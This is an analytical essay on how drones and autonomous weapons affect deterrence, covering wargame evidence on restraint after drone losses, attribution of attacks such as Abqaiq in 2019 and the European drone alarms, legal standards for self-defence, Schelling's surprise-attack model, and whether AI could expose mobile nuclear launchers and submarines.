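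In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read an otherwise identical scenario in which it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board had died.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four drone teams did. Two of those three wanted to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third wanted to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. An army colonel in the crewed games declared that the gloves were off. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", and a player on it asked where to bury the survivors. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

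Seven teams are too few for statistics, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site that had fired. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had survived. This suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as graver than an attack on a drone, whether or not anyone dies.

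Donald Trump reasoned similarly in 2019, after Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. He said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

The wargames have clear limits. The players were all on the American side and played against a script instead of an opponent. Most were the kind of people who would advise elected leaders on how to respond, and the leaders themselves might worry more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them.

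A more important limit for surprise attack is that the scenario involved only the loss of an unarmed drone, so it doesn't show how a government would react when drones kill its soldiers or burn its bombers. That government has its own losses to avenge, whether or not the attacker put anyone at risk. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make it easier for their owner not to retaliate when they are lost, without making the state they attack any less likely to retaliate.

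Restraint after the loss of a drone may even encourage people to shoot drones down. Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, reports that officers in one survey were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Iranian Shahed 129 than an equally threatening crewed Su-25. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, NATO members in 2025 typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but merely intercepted three Russian fighters that flew into Estonian airspace that September.

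### More clashes, but milder ones?

According to Alnajar's summary, Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones produce "more but milder conflicts". Leaders use force where they would not have risked a pilot, and the resulting incidents are less likely to escalate. In a passage that Schleusener quotes, Lin-Greenberg calls this greater readiness to use force a "moral hazard", the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences.

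Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines the two effects into a judgement about total violence. The objection is strong, because the balance depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that drones triple the number of incidents between two rivals and halve the chance that any one of them leads to war. The overall risk of war would rise by half. If incidents instead rose by only 50 per cent, the risk would fall by a quarter.

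The book's historical cases are also of limited help with recent wars. They end in May 2022, before most of Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones and before Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024. In those campaigns, governments used drones to bombard targets, often in large numbers, and it would be rash to predict the effects of such attacks from the loss of a single reconnaissance aircraft.

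Lin-Greenberg's experiments did not test autonomy either. In 2025 he told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy was an unanswered question. The restraint he found would probably carry over to the loss of an autonomous drone, since it also has nobody on board. It is harder to say how a government would react if such a drone picked the wrong target and killed some of its citizens.

### Is a cheap threat believable?

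Uncrewed weapons reduce the risk to a government's own soldiers, but that risk may have helped deterrence. Deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat. According to a long tradition in strategy, associated with the economist Thomas Schelling, people have more reason to believe a threat when making it involves sacrifice or risk. A government that stations ten thousand soldiers on an ally's border puts their lives at stake. A bluffing government would hesitate to do this, so the deployment is evidence that the government means to fight. Sending a squadron of drones risks much less, so a bluffer could do it too.

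Amy Zegart (2014), a political scientist at Stanford, challenged this view. She suggested that threats to use armed drones, which are cheap, might become more effective than threats to send ground troops, which are expensive. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* sets out her later reasoning. In a long and costly war, an opponent can hope that the intervening state will lose patience and go home, but that hope is weaker if the state loses no soldiers and can keep attacking for years. She also argues that the certainty of precise punishment can affect an opponent's psychology. When she surveyed 259 foreign military officers, she found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed.

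American players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were less willing to give up the signal sent by risking a crew. In one scenario, they planned a show of force after a rival tested a long-range missile. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that some players chose a B-2 bomber over a similar uncrewed aircraft because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both. Lin-Greenberg said the crewed bomber signalled resolve and the uncrewed one signalled capability.

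An opponent may want to know both whether a state will carry out its threat and how far it will go if its drones fail. Separating these questions makes the two results easier to reconcile. A threat to send drones is quite believable because carrying it out requires so little sacrifice, but for the same reason the attack reveals little about the second question. Zegart's argument is therefore strongest for a campaign that drones can sustain by themselves, and weaker for a promise to defend an ally whatever the sacrifice.

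Zegart wrote about armed drones such as the Predator and Reaper and their likely successors. Autonomy would strengthen her point about endurance, since the attacker would need fewer crews. It could weaken her point about precision, because a state that does not know exactly what its weapon will hit cannot promise to punish a particular person or unit.

*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that autonomous weapons would mainly help strong states threaten weak ones. A strong state could make its threats credible without traditional, more expensive signals such as tripwires, which are small forces stationed where an enemy attack would be likely to kill them and draw their country into the war. The weapons would have little effect between states that can badly hurt each other, and governments would still have to put people at risk to show they were serious.

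This matters for deterrence if robots replace soldiers in a tripwire force. A garrison of robots on an ally's border might fight well, but an enemy could destroy it without killing anyone. The government that sent it would then face much the same choice as Lin-Greenberg's drone teams, none of which retaliated.

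## Can the victim tell who attacked?

The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargame knew that Katunia had shot down their aircraft, but a government that loses an oil plant to drones may not know whom to punish. While air defences can shoot down a drone no matter who sent it, a threat of punishment works only if the attacker expects the victim to identify them.

### The punishment calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is worth 10 to a government and that punishment would mean a loss of 40. If the government sees a 0.5 chance that the victim will identify and punish it, the expected loss is 0.5 × 40 = 20, twice the gain, so it holds back. If the chance falls to 0.2, the expected loss is only 8 and the government gains by attacking. The break-even chance is 0.25.

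To punish an attack, the victim must both identify the attacker and retaliate. A victim that identifies the attacker half the time, and retaliates in half of those cases, punishes one attack in four, which is the rate at which the attacker breaks even.

The victim could threaten a heavier punishment. At a chance of 0.2, any punishment above 50 would deter. But a government will probably want to be surer who attacked before it bombs a capital than before it expels diplomats, so it may be less likely to carry out the heavier threat.

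Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. Suppose a government with a bad reputation expects a 0.3 chance of being punished for others' attacks if it does nothing. Attacking raises that chance to 0.5, which adds only 0.2 × 40 = 8 to its expected loss. It attacks, even though the victim catches it as often as in the first case.

### What gives an attacker away

Investigators normally combine several kinds of evidence, and autonomy affects some of them much more than others.

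| Evidence | What it can reveal | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch site | The territory or ship the weapon came from | The crew can be gone before the strike, but fuel still limits the range |
| Radio link | The operator's position | The weapon needs no link |
| Captured crew | Nationality, unit and orders | Nobody has to stay within radio range, though police may still catch those who launched it |
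| Wreckage | Maker, parts and software | It remains, and may contain more data |
| Intelligence | Orders, payments and preparations | People still plan and launch the attack, but fewer need to know |
| Motive | Who stood to gain | Nothing |

Al-Qaeda attacked the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq in 2006 with men and car bombs. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill 2024) recounts that guards discovered and killed the attackers, which left the authorities with bodies to identify. When drones and missiles hit the same plant in 2019, there were no attackers at the scene to catch.

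Much of this loss predates autonomy, because a cruise missile on a fixed route also has no crew and needs no radio link. Autonomy makes a bigger difference for cheap short-range drones, whose pilots usually have to maintain a traceable signal until the strike.

Wreckage may become more informative, because an autonomous weapon has to carry information that a pilot would otherwise supply, such as pictures of its targets and of the ground along its route. Terrain images like those in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage might show which direction a drone came from. But a careful attacker can encrypt the data or plant misleading information.

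Investigators can also try to trace parts through their sales and shipments. A United Nations panel of experts monitored the arms embargo on the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. In its final report on 2019 (United Nations, 2020), the panel described an engine from the debris of early Houthi drones. The engine had left Germany in July 2015 and travelled through Greece and Turkey to a logistics company in Tehran. In another case, shipping labels on almost three tonnes of drone parts led the panel to a company in Hong Kong and a recipient in Muscat. The panel asked Oman who had collected the cargo at the airport but got no reply.

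Investigators can therefore trace parts through much of a supply chain and still reach only a middleman. Most of the parts were ordinary civilian goods, so manufacturers and customs officers usually didn't know what they were for. O'Neill judges that armed groups can already obtain the hardware, software and expertise for a crude autonomous weapon. If anyone can buy the parts, tracing them shows where they were bought, but not necessarily who used the weapon.

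### The attack on Abqaiq

Early on 14 September 2019, at least 25 drones and cruise missiles headed for the Abqaiq plant and the Khurais oil field. The drones hit Abqaiq at least 18 times in nine minutes, four missiles hit Khurais, and three more missiles came down in the desert. Saudi oil production fell overnight from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million, a loss of roughly 5 per cent of world output.

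There is no public evidence that these weapons selected their own targets. The missiles at Khurais hit four towers in precisely the same place, which fits coordinates programmed beforehand. The case is useful here because it shows how much investigators can learn when there is no crew.

The Houthis, who were at war with a Saudi-led coalition, claimed the attack almost at once and said they had used ten drones. Within hours, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran, which supports the Houthis, and said there was no evidence that the attack had come from Yemen. According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2020), European powers and Saudi Arabia also blamed Iran, which denied any involvement. On 18 September the Houthis added that they had launched from three places and had used a new drone that could drop four bombs. They promised pictures "soon", but the UN panel had seen none by the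 time it reported.

The panel tested the Houthi claim by visiting the sites and examining the damage. It concluded that the weapons had reached Abqaiq from the north or north-west and Khurais from the north or north-east, whereas Yemen lies to the south. Surveillance camera footage confirmed the direction at Khurais.

The panel also estimated each weapon's range from its fuel capacity, fuel consumption and speed. The drone's main tank held 25 litres and its engine burned about 8.2 litres an hour, enough for about three hours. At 180 to 210 kilometres an hour, that gives a range of 540 to 630 kilometres. A government told the panel that the drone had a second tank, which would raise the range to between 760 and 900 kilometres. The missile carried up to 212 litres, enough for about 68 minutes, or around 800 kilometres. All of these ranges are shorter than the distance from Houthi territory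 to either target, which is about 1,000 kilometres for Khurais and 1,200 for Abqaiq.

The panel considered whether the Houthis might have launched the weapons from somewhere nearer, such as a ship or inside Saudi Arabia. It thought this highly unlikely, given how complex the operation was, and concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack. Reuters reported the finding on 8 January 2020, almost four months after the attack. The panel did not say who was responsible, which, as The National noted, was not part of its task.

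Establishing where the weapons came from took nine months. In June 2020, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) assessed that the missiles and drones, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin. One manufacturer said it had exported the missiles' fuel pressure sensors to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. The debris also matched missile sections that the US Navy had seized from a boat in the Arabian Sea. According to Crisis Group, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, rejected the report and claimed that the United States had coerced the UN into relying on forged documents.

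Even if the UN was right about the weapons' origin, that doesn't establish who launched them. The panel thought the same types had been fired from Yemen in other attacks that year, so either an Iranian or a Houthi crew could have launched an Iranian missile. The range and direction of the Abqaiq attack make a launch from Yemen very unlikely. Iran is the obvious remaining suspect, but no public evidence has identified the launch site or who gave the order. The United States argued that the panel's report supported its conclusion that Iran was responsible (Crisis Group quotes the statement). The report does make that conclusion more likely, because it rules out the main alternative, but the panel itself did not draw it.

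The United States responded with sanctions and sent more troops to Saudi Arabia, but did not bomb Iran. Doubt about the attacker can't fully explain this restraint, since Washington had named a culprit within hours. But doubt may have made it harder to win support for a stronger response.

### Drones over European airports and bases

Everyone agreed that an attack had taken place in Saudi Arabia, but investigators in Europe have often been unable to establish that there was a drone at all.

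On 22 September 2025 Copenhagen Airport stopped flights because of objects in its airspace. Over the following days, other Danish airports and the air force's main fighter base did the same. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incidents the most serious hybrid attacks (hostile acts short of open war) on Danish infrastructure yet, but did not directly say who was behind them. Many people blamed Russia, which denied it, and the Danish authorities looked into ships with links to Russia. Space War's *Why is Denmark being targeted with mystery drone flights?* (2025) lists possible reasons for choosing Denmark, including its support for Ukraine, its lack of defences against drones and an EU summit in Copenhagen that week.

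Danish police closed the Copenhagen Airport case on 25 June 2026, after nine months. The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) reports that they had no suspects and could neither confirm nor rule out drones around the airport. They still had witness statements and a few radar echoes that they could not explain, according to Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026). Eight of Denmark's twelve police districts had finished their own inquiries by then, and none could confirm that illegal drones had flown.

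A week earlier, the Danish armed forces had reached a different conclusion. They reported, based on soldiers' observations and technical data, that drones had flown over military sites several times that September. The two findings could both be true, since drones may have flown over the bases but not the airport, and the police needed evidence of a crime. The justice minister rightly remarked that in hybrid warfare the adversary does not reveal itself, but a lack of evidence is also consistent with there having been no adversary.

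Norwegian police gave up sooner, closing their inquiry into drones at Oslo Airport in November 2025 after about six weeks because they lacked evidence that any drones had been there.

Belgium had many more reports. TRT Haber's *Belçika'da Eylül 2025'ten bu yana 558 şüpheli dron tespit edildi* (2026) gives the national crisis centre's count of 558 reports between September 2025 and 21 January 2026. Of these, 130 concerned military sites and 66 concerned areas around nuclear sites. Brussels and Liège airports stopped flights a total of nine times. The interior minister, Bernard Quintin, warned that the count might be too high, though some flights might also have gone unreported.

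Belgian officials have given conflicting impressions of who was responsible for the drone flights. In November 2025 the defence minister named Russia as a suspect without publishing evidence. In January 2026 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti announced that Belgium had admitted Russia was not involved. But according to the intelligence report it quoted, people had often mistaken aircraft or stars for drones, other sightings were real, and investigators were still examining whether those were part of a Russian campaign. That month, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Quintin said the security services had found that a state was behind the flights, most likely Russia.

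The alarms continued in 2026. Luxembourg's only airport closed for several hours on 18 September after reports of unauthorised drones. *Alerte aux drones* (Marques, 2026) reports that an official analysis two months later could not determine whether there had been any. In November the US Air Force reported suspected drones near its base at Lakenheath in England, and Genoa's airport closed for four hours after controllers saw two drones. *Unidentified drones prompt closure of Genoa airport* (Report, 2026) says that police are investigating where they came from.

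None of this shows that the drones, where they existed, were autonomous. The main obstacle for investigators was the lack of wreckage, because a drone that flies home leaves none. An armed attack usually leaves craters and debris, so these cases are better evidence about spying and harassment than about attacks. But they show the danger of acting on an early suspicion. If Denmark had retaliated against Russia in September 2025, it would have done so partly over an airport closure that its police could not later connect to a drone.

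### What the law requires

A government that retaliates also has to justify itself to allies and courts. The main rules in international law for deciding which state is responsible for an attack are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its army. Under Article 8, it is also responsible for what a group does on its instructions or under its direction or control.

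Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its acts. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that funding, training and arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, it would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the Contras committed the abuses. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group as enough, but the International Court kept to its stricter test in 2007.

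If Iranian soldiers launched the attack on Abqaiq, Iran is responsible for it under Article 4. If the Houthis had launched it, the supply of Iranian missiles alone would not make Iran responsible for the attack, even though the supply broke the arms embargo.

It can be hard to establish who controls a group of fighters even when they operate openly. The UN panel on Yemen tried to work out who commanded the Security Belt Forces, a militia in the country's south. In March 2018 Yemen's government said it had no command over them. It then claimed complete command until June 2019, and in September 2019 it said it had never had operational control and that the United Arab Emirates did. The Emirates denied leading the militia. The panel could at least ask who paid the fighters and gave them orders, but when nobody admits to launching a drone, investigators may not know which group to ask about.

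Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not specify how certain a victim must be of who attacked it, but the International Court of Justice has placed the burden of proof on the state that uses force in self-defence.

The clearest example is from April 1988, when the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. Four days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Its main evidence that Iran had laid the mine was that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian mines, including some on an Iranian ship that American forces had captured. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept that the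 United States had acted in lawful self-defence. Investigators would have similar evidence after an anonymous drone attack, because they would know who made the drone but have no witness to the launch.

Waiting for better evidence creates a different legal problem, because self-defence is supposed to stop an attack or prevent the next one. Most lawyers regard armed punishment after the fact as an unlawful reprisal. A government that spent nine months tracing pressure sensors would find it harder to claim force was still necessary, unless it could show more attacks were coming.

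Victims may also look to the territory from which an attack came. Some states claim a controversial right to use force against an armed group inside another country, without that country's consent, if its government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, fears that AI would stretch this doctrine too far. Poor countries would be least able to stop groups from launching sophisticated attacks from their soil, so they would be most exposed to foreign strikes for something they did not do. She would prefer to drop "unable" from the test. That would protect weak states but leave victims with fewer lawful options when a cooperative government cannot find the group.

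### Does the purpose reveal the attacker?

A state that attacks usually wants something, and often has to reveal its identity to get it. An invader's troops cross the border. A government that bombs its neighbour to win a concession has to let the neighbour know what to concede and to whom. Anonymous attacks during an open war also rarely stay mysterious for long, because there is an obvious enemy.

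This objection is strong. Staying anonymous makes an attack less valuable when it prevents the attacker from making a demand. In the earlier example, a 0.2 chance of punishment gave an expected loss of 8, too little to deter an attack worth 10. If having to stay silent reduces the attack's value to 5, the same threat deters it.

But someone else can make the demand. Six days after the attack on Abqaiq, a Houthi leader offered to stop missile attacks on Saudi Arabia in return for the reopening of Sanaa's airport and open access to the port of Hudaydah. The Houthis had already claimed the Abqaiq attack, but according to the UN panel, they did not launch it. Whoever did could pressure Saudi Arabia while the Houthis took the credit.

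An attacker may also be content for the victim to guess who was responsible, as long as the victim cannot prove it. A government may feel threatened by an attack and strongly suspect who carried it out, yet fail to convince its allies to join in a response. Some attacks achieve their purpose whether or not the victim learns who did it, such as killing a scientist, destroying a radar before a later crisis or testing an air defence. An armed group that wants two states to fight each other may also attack one so that it blames the other.

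Motive is also risky evidence because it tends to point to whichever state people already suspect. Russia had plausible reasons to send drones over Copenhagen, but those reasons would have been just as plausible if the reported drones had actually been stars. Motive is the strongest evidence when an attack is large, only a few states could have carried it out, and one of them clearly gains. It is weakest after a small attack with cheap drones, because many people could have done it and the damage may be too slight to justify the risk of punishing the wrong party.

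## Why does the possibility of a surprise attack undermine deterrence?

A surprise attack may destroy the bombers and missiles the victim would have used to retaliate, leaving it unable to punish the attacker even if it knows who attacked. An attacker who expects this has less to fear. A government that threatens to retaliate also implies that its rival will be safe if the rival doesn't attack. If the rival expects a surprise attack anyway, holding back won't keep it safe, and it may decide to strike first.

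### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to work out when two such governments would end up in a war that neither wanted. The paper, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), opens with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and the man may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Either may then shoot first, for fear that the other will shoot in self-defence.

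People in that situation might shoot out of panic. Schelling wanted to know whether two calm people who fully understood their situation could also reason themselves into shooting.

### A threshold for attack

A simplified version of the problem has three outcomes. Each government loses nothing if there is peace, *a* if it strikes first, and *b*, which is larger than *a*, if it is struck first. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. If the government waits, its expected loss is *p* × *b*. If it strikes, it loses *a* for certain. Striking therefore has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

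Suppose that *b* is 100. If the victim of a first strike could still hit back hard, *a* might be 60, and a government would strike only if it thought an attack on itself was more than 60 per cent likely. Better weapons might destroy more of the victim's forces and lower *a* to 20, which would lower the threshold to 20 per cent. The government still much prefers peace and is no more aggressive than before. But if it sees a 30 per cent chance of an attack, it now has a reason to strike first that it did not have with the old weapons.

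Protecting forces has the opposite effect. If a government shelters its bombers, reducing *b* from 100 to 40, its own threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The other side's threshold rises too, because more of the bombers would survive a first strike and their retaliation would do more damage.

### How one side's fear feeds the other's

Schelling used a slightly richer game. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, being surprised is worth −0.5, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. He also gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it made no sense to, whether through irrationality, a hidden preference for war or a mistake, and both players know both chances.

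If each chance is 0.2, a player who plans to hold back can expect 0.64 and one who attacks can expect 0.4, so both hold back. If each chance is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The change comes at 0.5. This version of the game doesn't produce the spiral of fear that Schelling was looking for. The risk of war either stays where it started or rises to certainty. One unreliable player is enough to make war certain, since the other will attack to protect itself and the first, expecting that, will attack too.

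Fear of surprise attack spirals if it changes how likely each side is to attack by mistake. Fear might make a nervous householder more likely to do so unintentionally, but it can have the same effect on a calm government through its warning system. An operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and set off a counterattack. On a fixed budget, making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will sensibly require less proof before it responds, which makes a false alarm more dangerous for its rival. The rival then has good reason to require less proof too.

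An example with invented numbers shows how this interacts with the threshold. Suppose each government has a 0.1 chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to fear, and its jumpier warning system adds 0.8 times its estimate of the chance that the other will attack. Both chances rise to 0.18 after the first round of reactions and to about 0.24 after the second, and they eventually settle at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, neither government ever has a reason to attack deliberately, though the danger of an unintended war grows fivefold. With a threshold of 0.2, both have a reason to attack deliberately after the second round.

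Schelling showed that both sides would be better off with less sensitive alarms. But neither can see how much proof the other requires, because this depends partly on instructions about how long to wait and what risks to accept.

He also found that a government can gain by visibly giving up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack, since a rival who feels safer is less likely to attack. He compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault; if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

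The danger grows when a third party can get involved. Schelling credits the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with the point that a mischievous outsider might provoke two rivals into war through an act that can't be clearly traced to anyone. An anonymous drone strike on a radar station during a crisis could do this, because each rival would know that the other had a motive to blind it.

### What the model leaves out

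The threshold model allows a government only to strike or wait, but real governments can also move their aircraft to other airfields, put forces on alert, call the other side or offer a concession. In the model, *a* and *b* are known numbers, although leaders can only guess how well a first strike would work and may guess too high. It also leaves out the time available to decide, the anger an aggressor may face at home and abroad, and the possibility that both sides attack at the same moment.

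The most important omission from the surprise-attack argument is bargaining. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that preemptive considerations alone don't explain why rational states fight, because they would usually do better to agree on whatever the war would have settled and avoid the losses of fighting it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 20. Each can then expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each side at least 30. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each can expect 40 from striking first, and only divisions that give each side at least 40 satisfy both. If the first striker wins 75 per cent of the time, each can expect 55. No division of 100 gives both sides 55, so any agreement leaves at least one of them with a reason to attack.

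Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* holds that a first-strike advantage rarely exceeds the costs of war, as the one in the last case does. But even a smaller advantage leaves fewer agreements that both sides would accept, so it can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons. Autonomous weapons seem more likely to contribute to war in this way than to cause one through fear alone.

### What might autonomy change?

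A large attack with crewed aircraft or ground troops usually takes preparation that others can detect, such as troop movements, extra fuel deliveries and a change in radio traffic. Autonomous weapons need fewer people and no control links, so preparations to use them may be harder to detect. For example, a lorry carrying drones can look like any other lorry. This makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed. It also makes it harder for a government that isn't planning an attack to convince others of that, because if an attack needs no visible preparations, their absence doesn't prove that no attack is coming.

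Autonomy could also make it easier to strike many places at once, which matters because the first explosion warns everyone else to move, hide or fire. Piloted drones in Ukraine typically require three to six people for each successful hit. At that rate, hitting 100 launchers at the same moment would take 300 to 600 people, all with working links. With autonomous weapons, most of those people would not be needed during the attack itself, although somebody would still have to build, transport and launch the drones.

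An attacker may hide weapons near their targets long before a crisis, as Ukraine did when it smuggled drones deep into Russia. They can then reach their targets in minutes, and a weapon that needs no pilot can wait without a signal that might reveal it. But batteries run down, and customs officers or passers-by may find the weapons. A government that finds one hidden weapon on its territory will wonder how many others it has missed, and may believe that an attack is imminent even if its rival placed the weapon only as a precaution.

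The last change is that forces that survive by hiding may become easier to find. The *Introduction* to a collection of essays on new technology and nuclear stability describes the worst combination, in which AI-assisted surveillance guides swarms of stealthy, long-range autonomous weapons and very fast missiles to mobile launchers and submarines. It cautiously calls the result "some additional risk" to these forces.

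An attack of this kind would not need nuclear weapons. The *Introduction* points out that the attacker might therefore expect the victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear weapons, even after losing many of its own. In the threshold model, that expectation lowers *a*. Relying on it is dangerous, since the victim may instead decide to use its remaining missiles before they are destroyed.

### Finding mobile launchers

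The argument is hardest to apply to nuclear forces, because an attacker has to destroy almost all of them. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists two ways to keep a second-strike capability besides large numbers, concealment and concrete: moving the weapons around, and loosening control so that more people (or machines) can order a launch. Autonomous weapons that search for targets mainly threaten concealment and movement, but a small drone can't do much damage to a missile under a thick concrete lid.

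Russia and China both keep some of their missiles on large trucks. AI might help to find them, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Spy satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already yield more data than analysts can examine, and software can be trained on plenty of pictures of the trucks, including some from military parades. In most public models of an attack on these trucks, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be with nuclear warheads, so it needs fewer warheads if it can narrow that area.

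The main difficulty in attacking a mobile launcher is delay. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even an attacker who knows where a launcher is must pass the location to a weapon and wait for it to arrive, by which time the launcher has moved. A truck that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour, compared with about 80 square kilometres after six minutes.

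An autonomous drone that is already overhead could almost eliminate this delay, since the same machine finds the launcher and attacks it. This is the strongest reason to think that autonomy adds something beyond better surveillance. But the drones would have to reach launchers deep inside a large country, stay there unnoticed, and find all of them within minutes or hours of one another. Smuggling in enough drones to cover a large part of Russia would be much harder than attacking a few airfields at known locations.

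The defender can also respond cheaply. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, mentioned decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers, and netting over roads. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in. To restore stability in a crisis, the defender might even attack the satellites that watch the launchers, although that would be provocative.

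### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are even harder to find. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. The submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another. He thinks AI would most plausibly help by combining faint clues, such as sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and traces of a wake on the surface. Autonomous underwater vehicles could carry some of the sensors.

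Horowitz doubts that such vehicles would make the sea transparent. They have to be quiet and stay out for a long time, but their small size limits their power supply, and communication under water is slow and difficult. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors. A navy can mislead those sensors by playing recordings of a submarine in a different place. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

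Between the 1960s and the 1980s, however, the US Navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy was never good enough at this for a disarming first strike, but its success suggests that one side can have an advantage for years before the other adapts, and the weaker side may not know how exposed it is.

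An attacker could avoid much of the search for its rival's weapons by striking in peacetime. In the newsletter essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale notes that most nuclear weapons are then in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons at known locations, so only a handful of submarines at sea would have to be found. But a government has the least reason to attack out of fear in peacetime, because no crisis has raised its estimate of *p*. The danger of a peacetime strike therefore comes mostly from a government that wants to disarm its rival anyway, rather than from mutual fear.

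### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 10 launchers would survive (100 × 0.1). The chance that none survives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
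| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, an attack fails to destroy all of them almost two times out of three. Achieving that 99 per cent may also require several tasks to succeed. If the attacker has to find, track, reach and destroy a launcher, each of those four steps must succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time. A single survivor can do enormous damage. Winter-Levy said that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

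Small arsenals are much less secure. If a state has ten launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, one will survive on average, and there is a 35 per cent chance that none will. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance that none will survive is 90 per cent. Horowitz expects the states that feel most vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be most tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces in response.

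Schelling did a similar calculation for the number of missiles. Suppose the victim needs 100 surviving missiles for a convincing retaliation, and each attacking missile has a 50-50 chance of destroying its target. To prevent that retaliation, the attacker has to fire just over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore make a first strike less attractive, which complicates the case for disarmament. Cheap drones would weaken this protection if they could reach and damage the missiles, because buying 2,400 drones is much easier than buying 2,400 nuclear missiles.

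### When one failure means a hundred

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In a real attack, many launchers would survive or be destroyed for the same reason. If every drone uses the same recognition software, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. Bad weather, a leaked plan or a jammed navigation signal could save dozens of launchers at once. Shared software can also help the attacker, since if it recognises one launcher under its netting, it may recognise them all.

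In an extreme case, suppose that the plan destroys all 100 launchers nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the expected number of survivors is still ten. But the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent instead of 1 in 38,000.

Reality lies somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows where. Common causes make a perfect first strike more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they also make a complete disaster more likely. A 10 per cent chance of facing 100 intact nuclear launchers would deter a cautious leader, but it might not deter one who already expects to be attacked.

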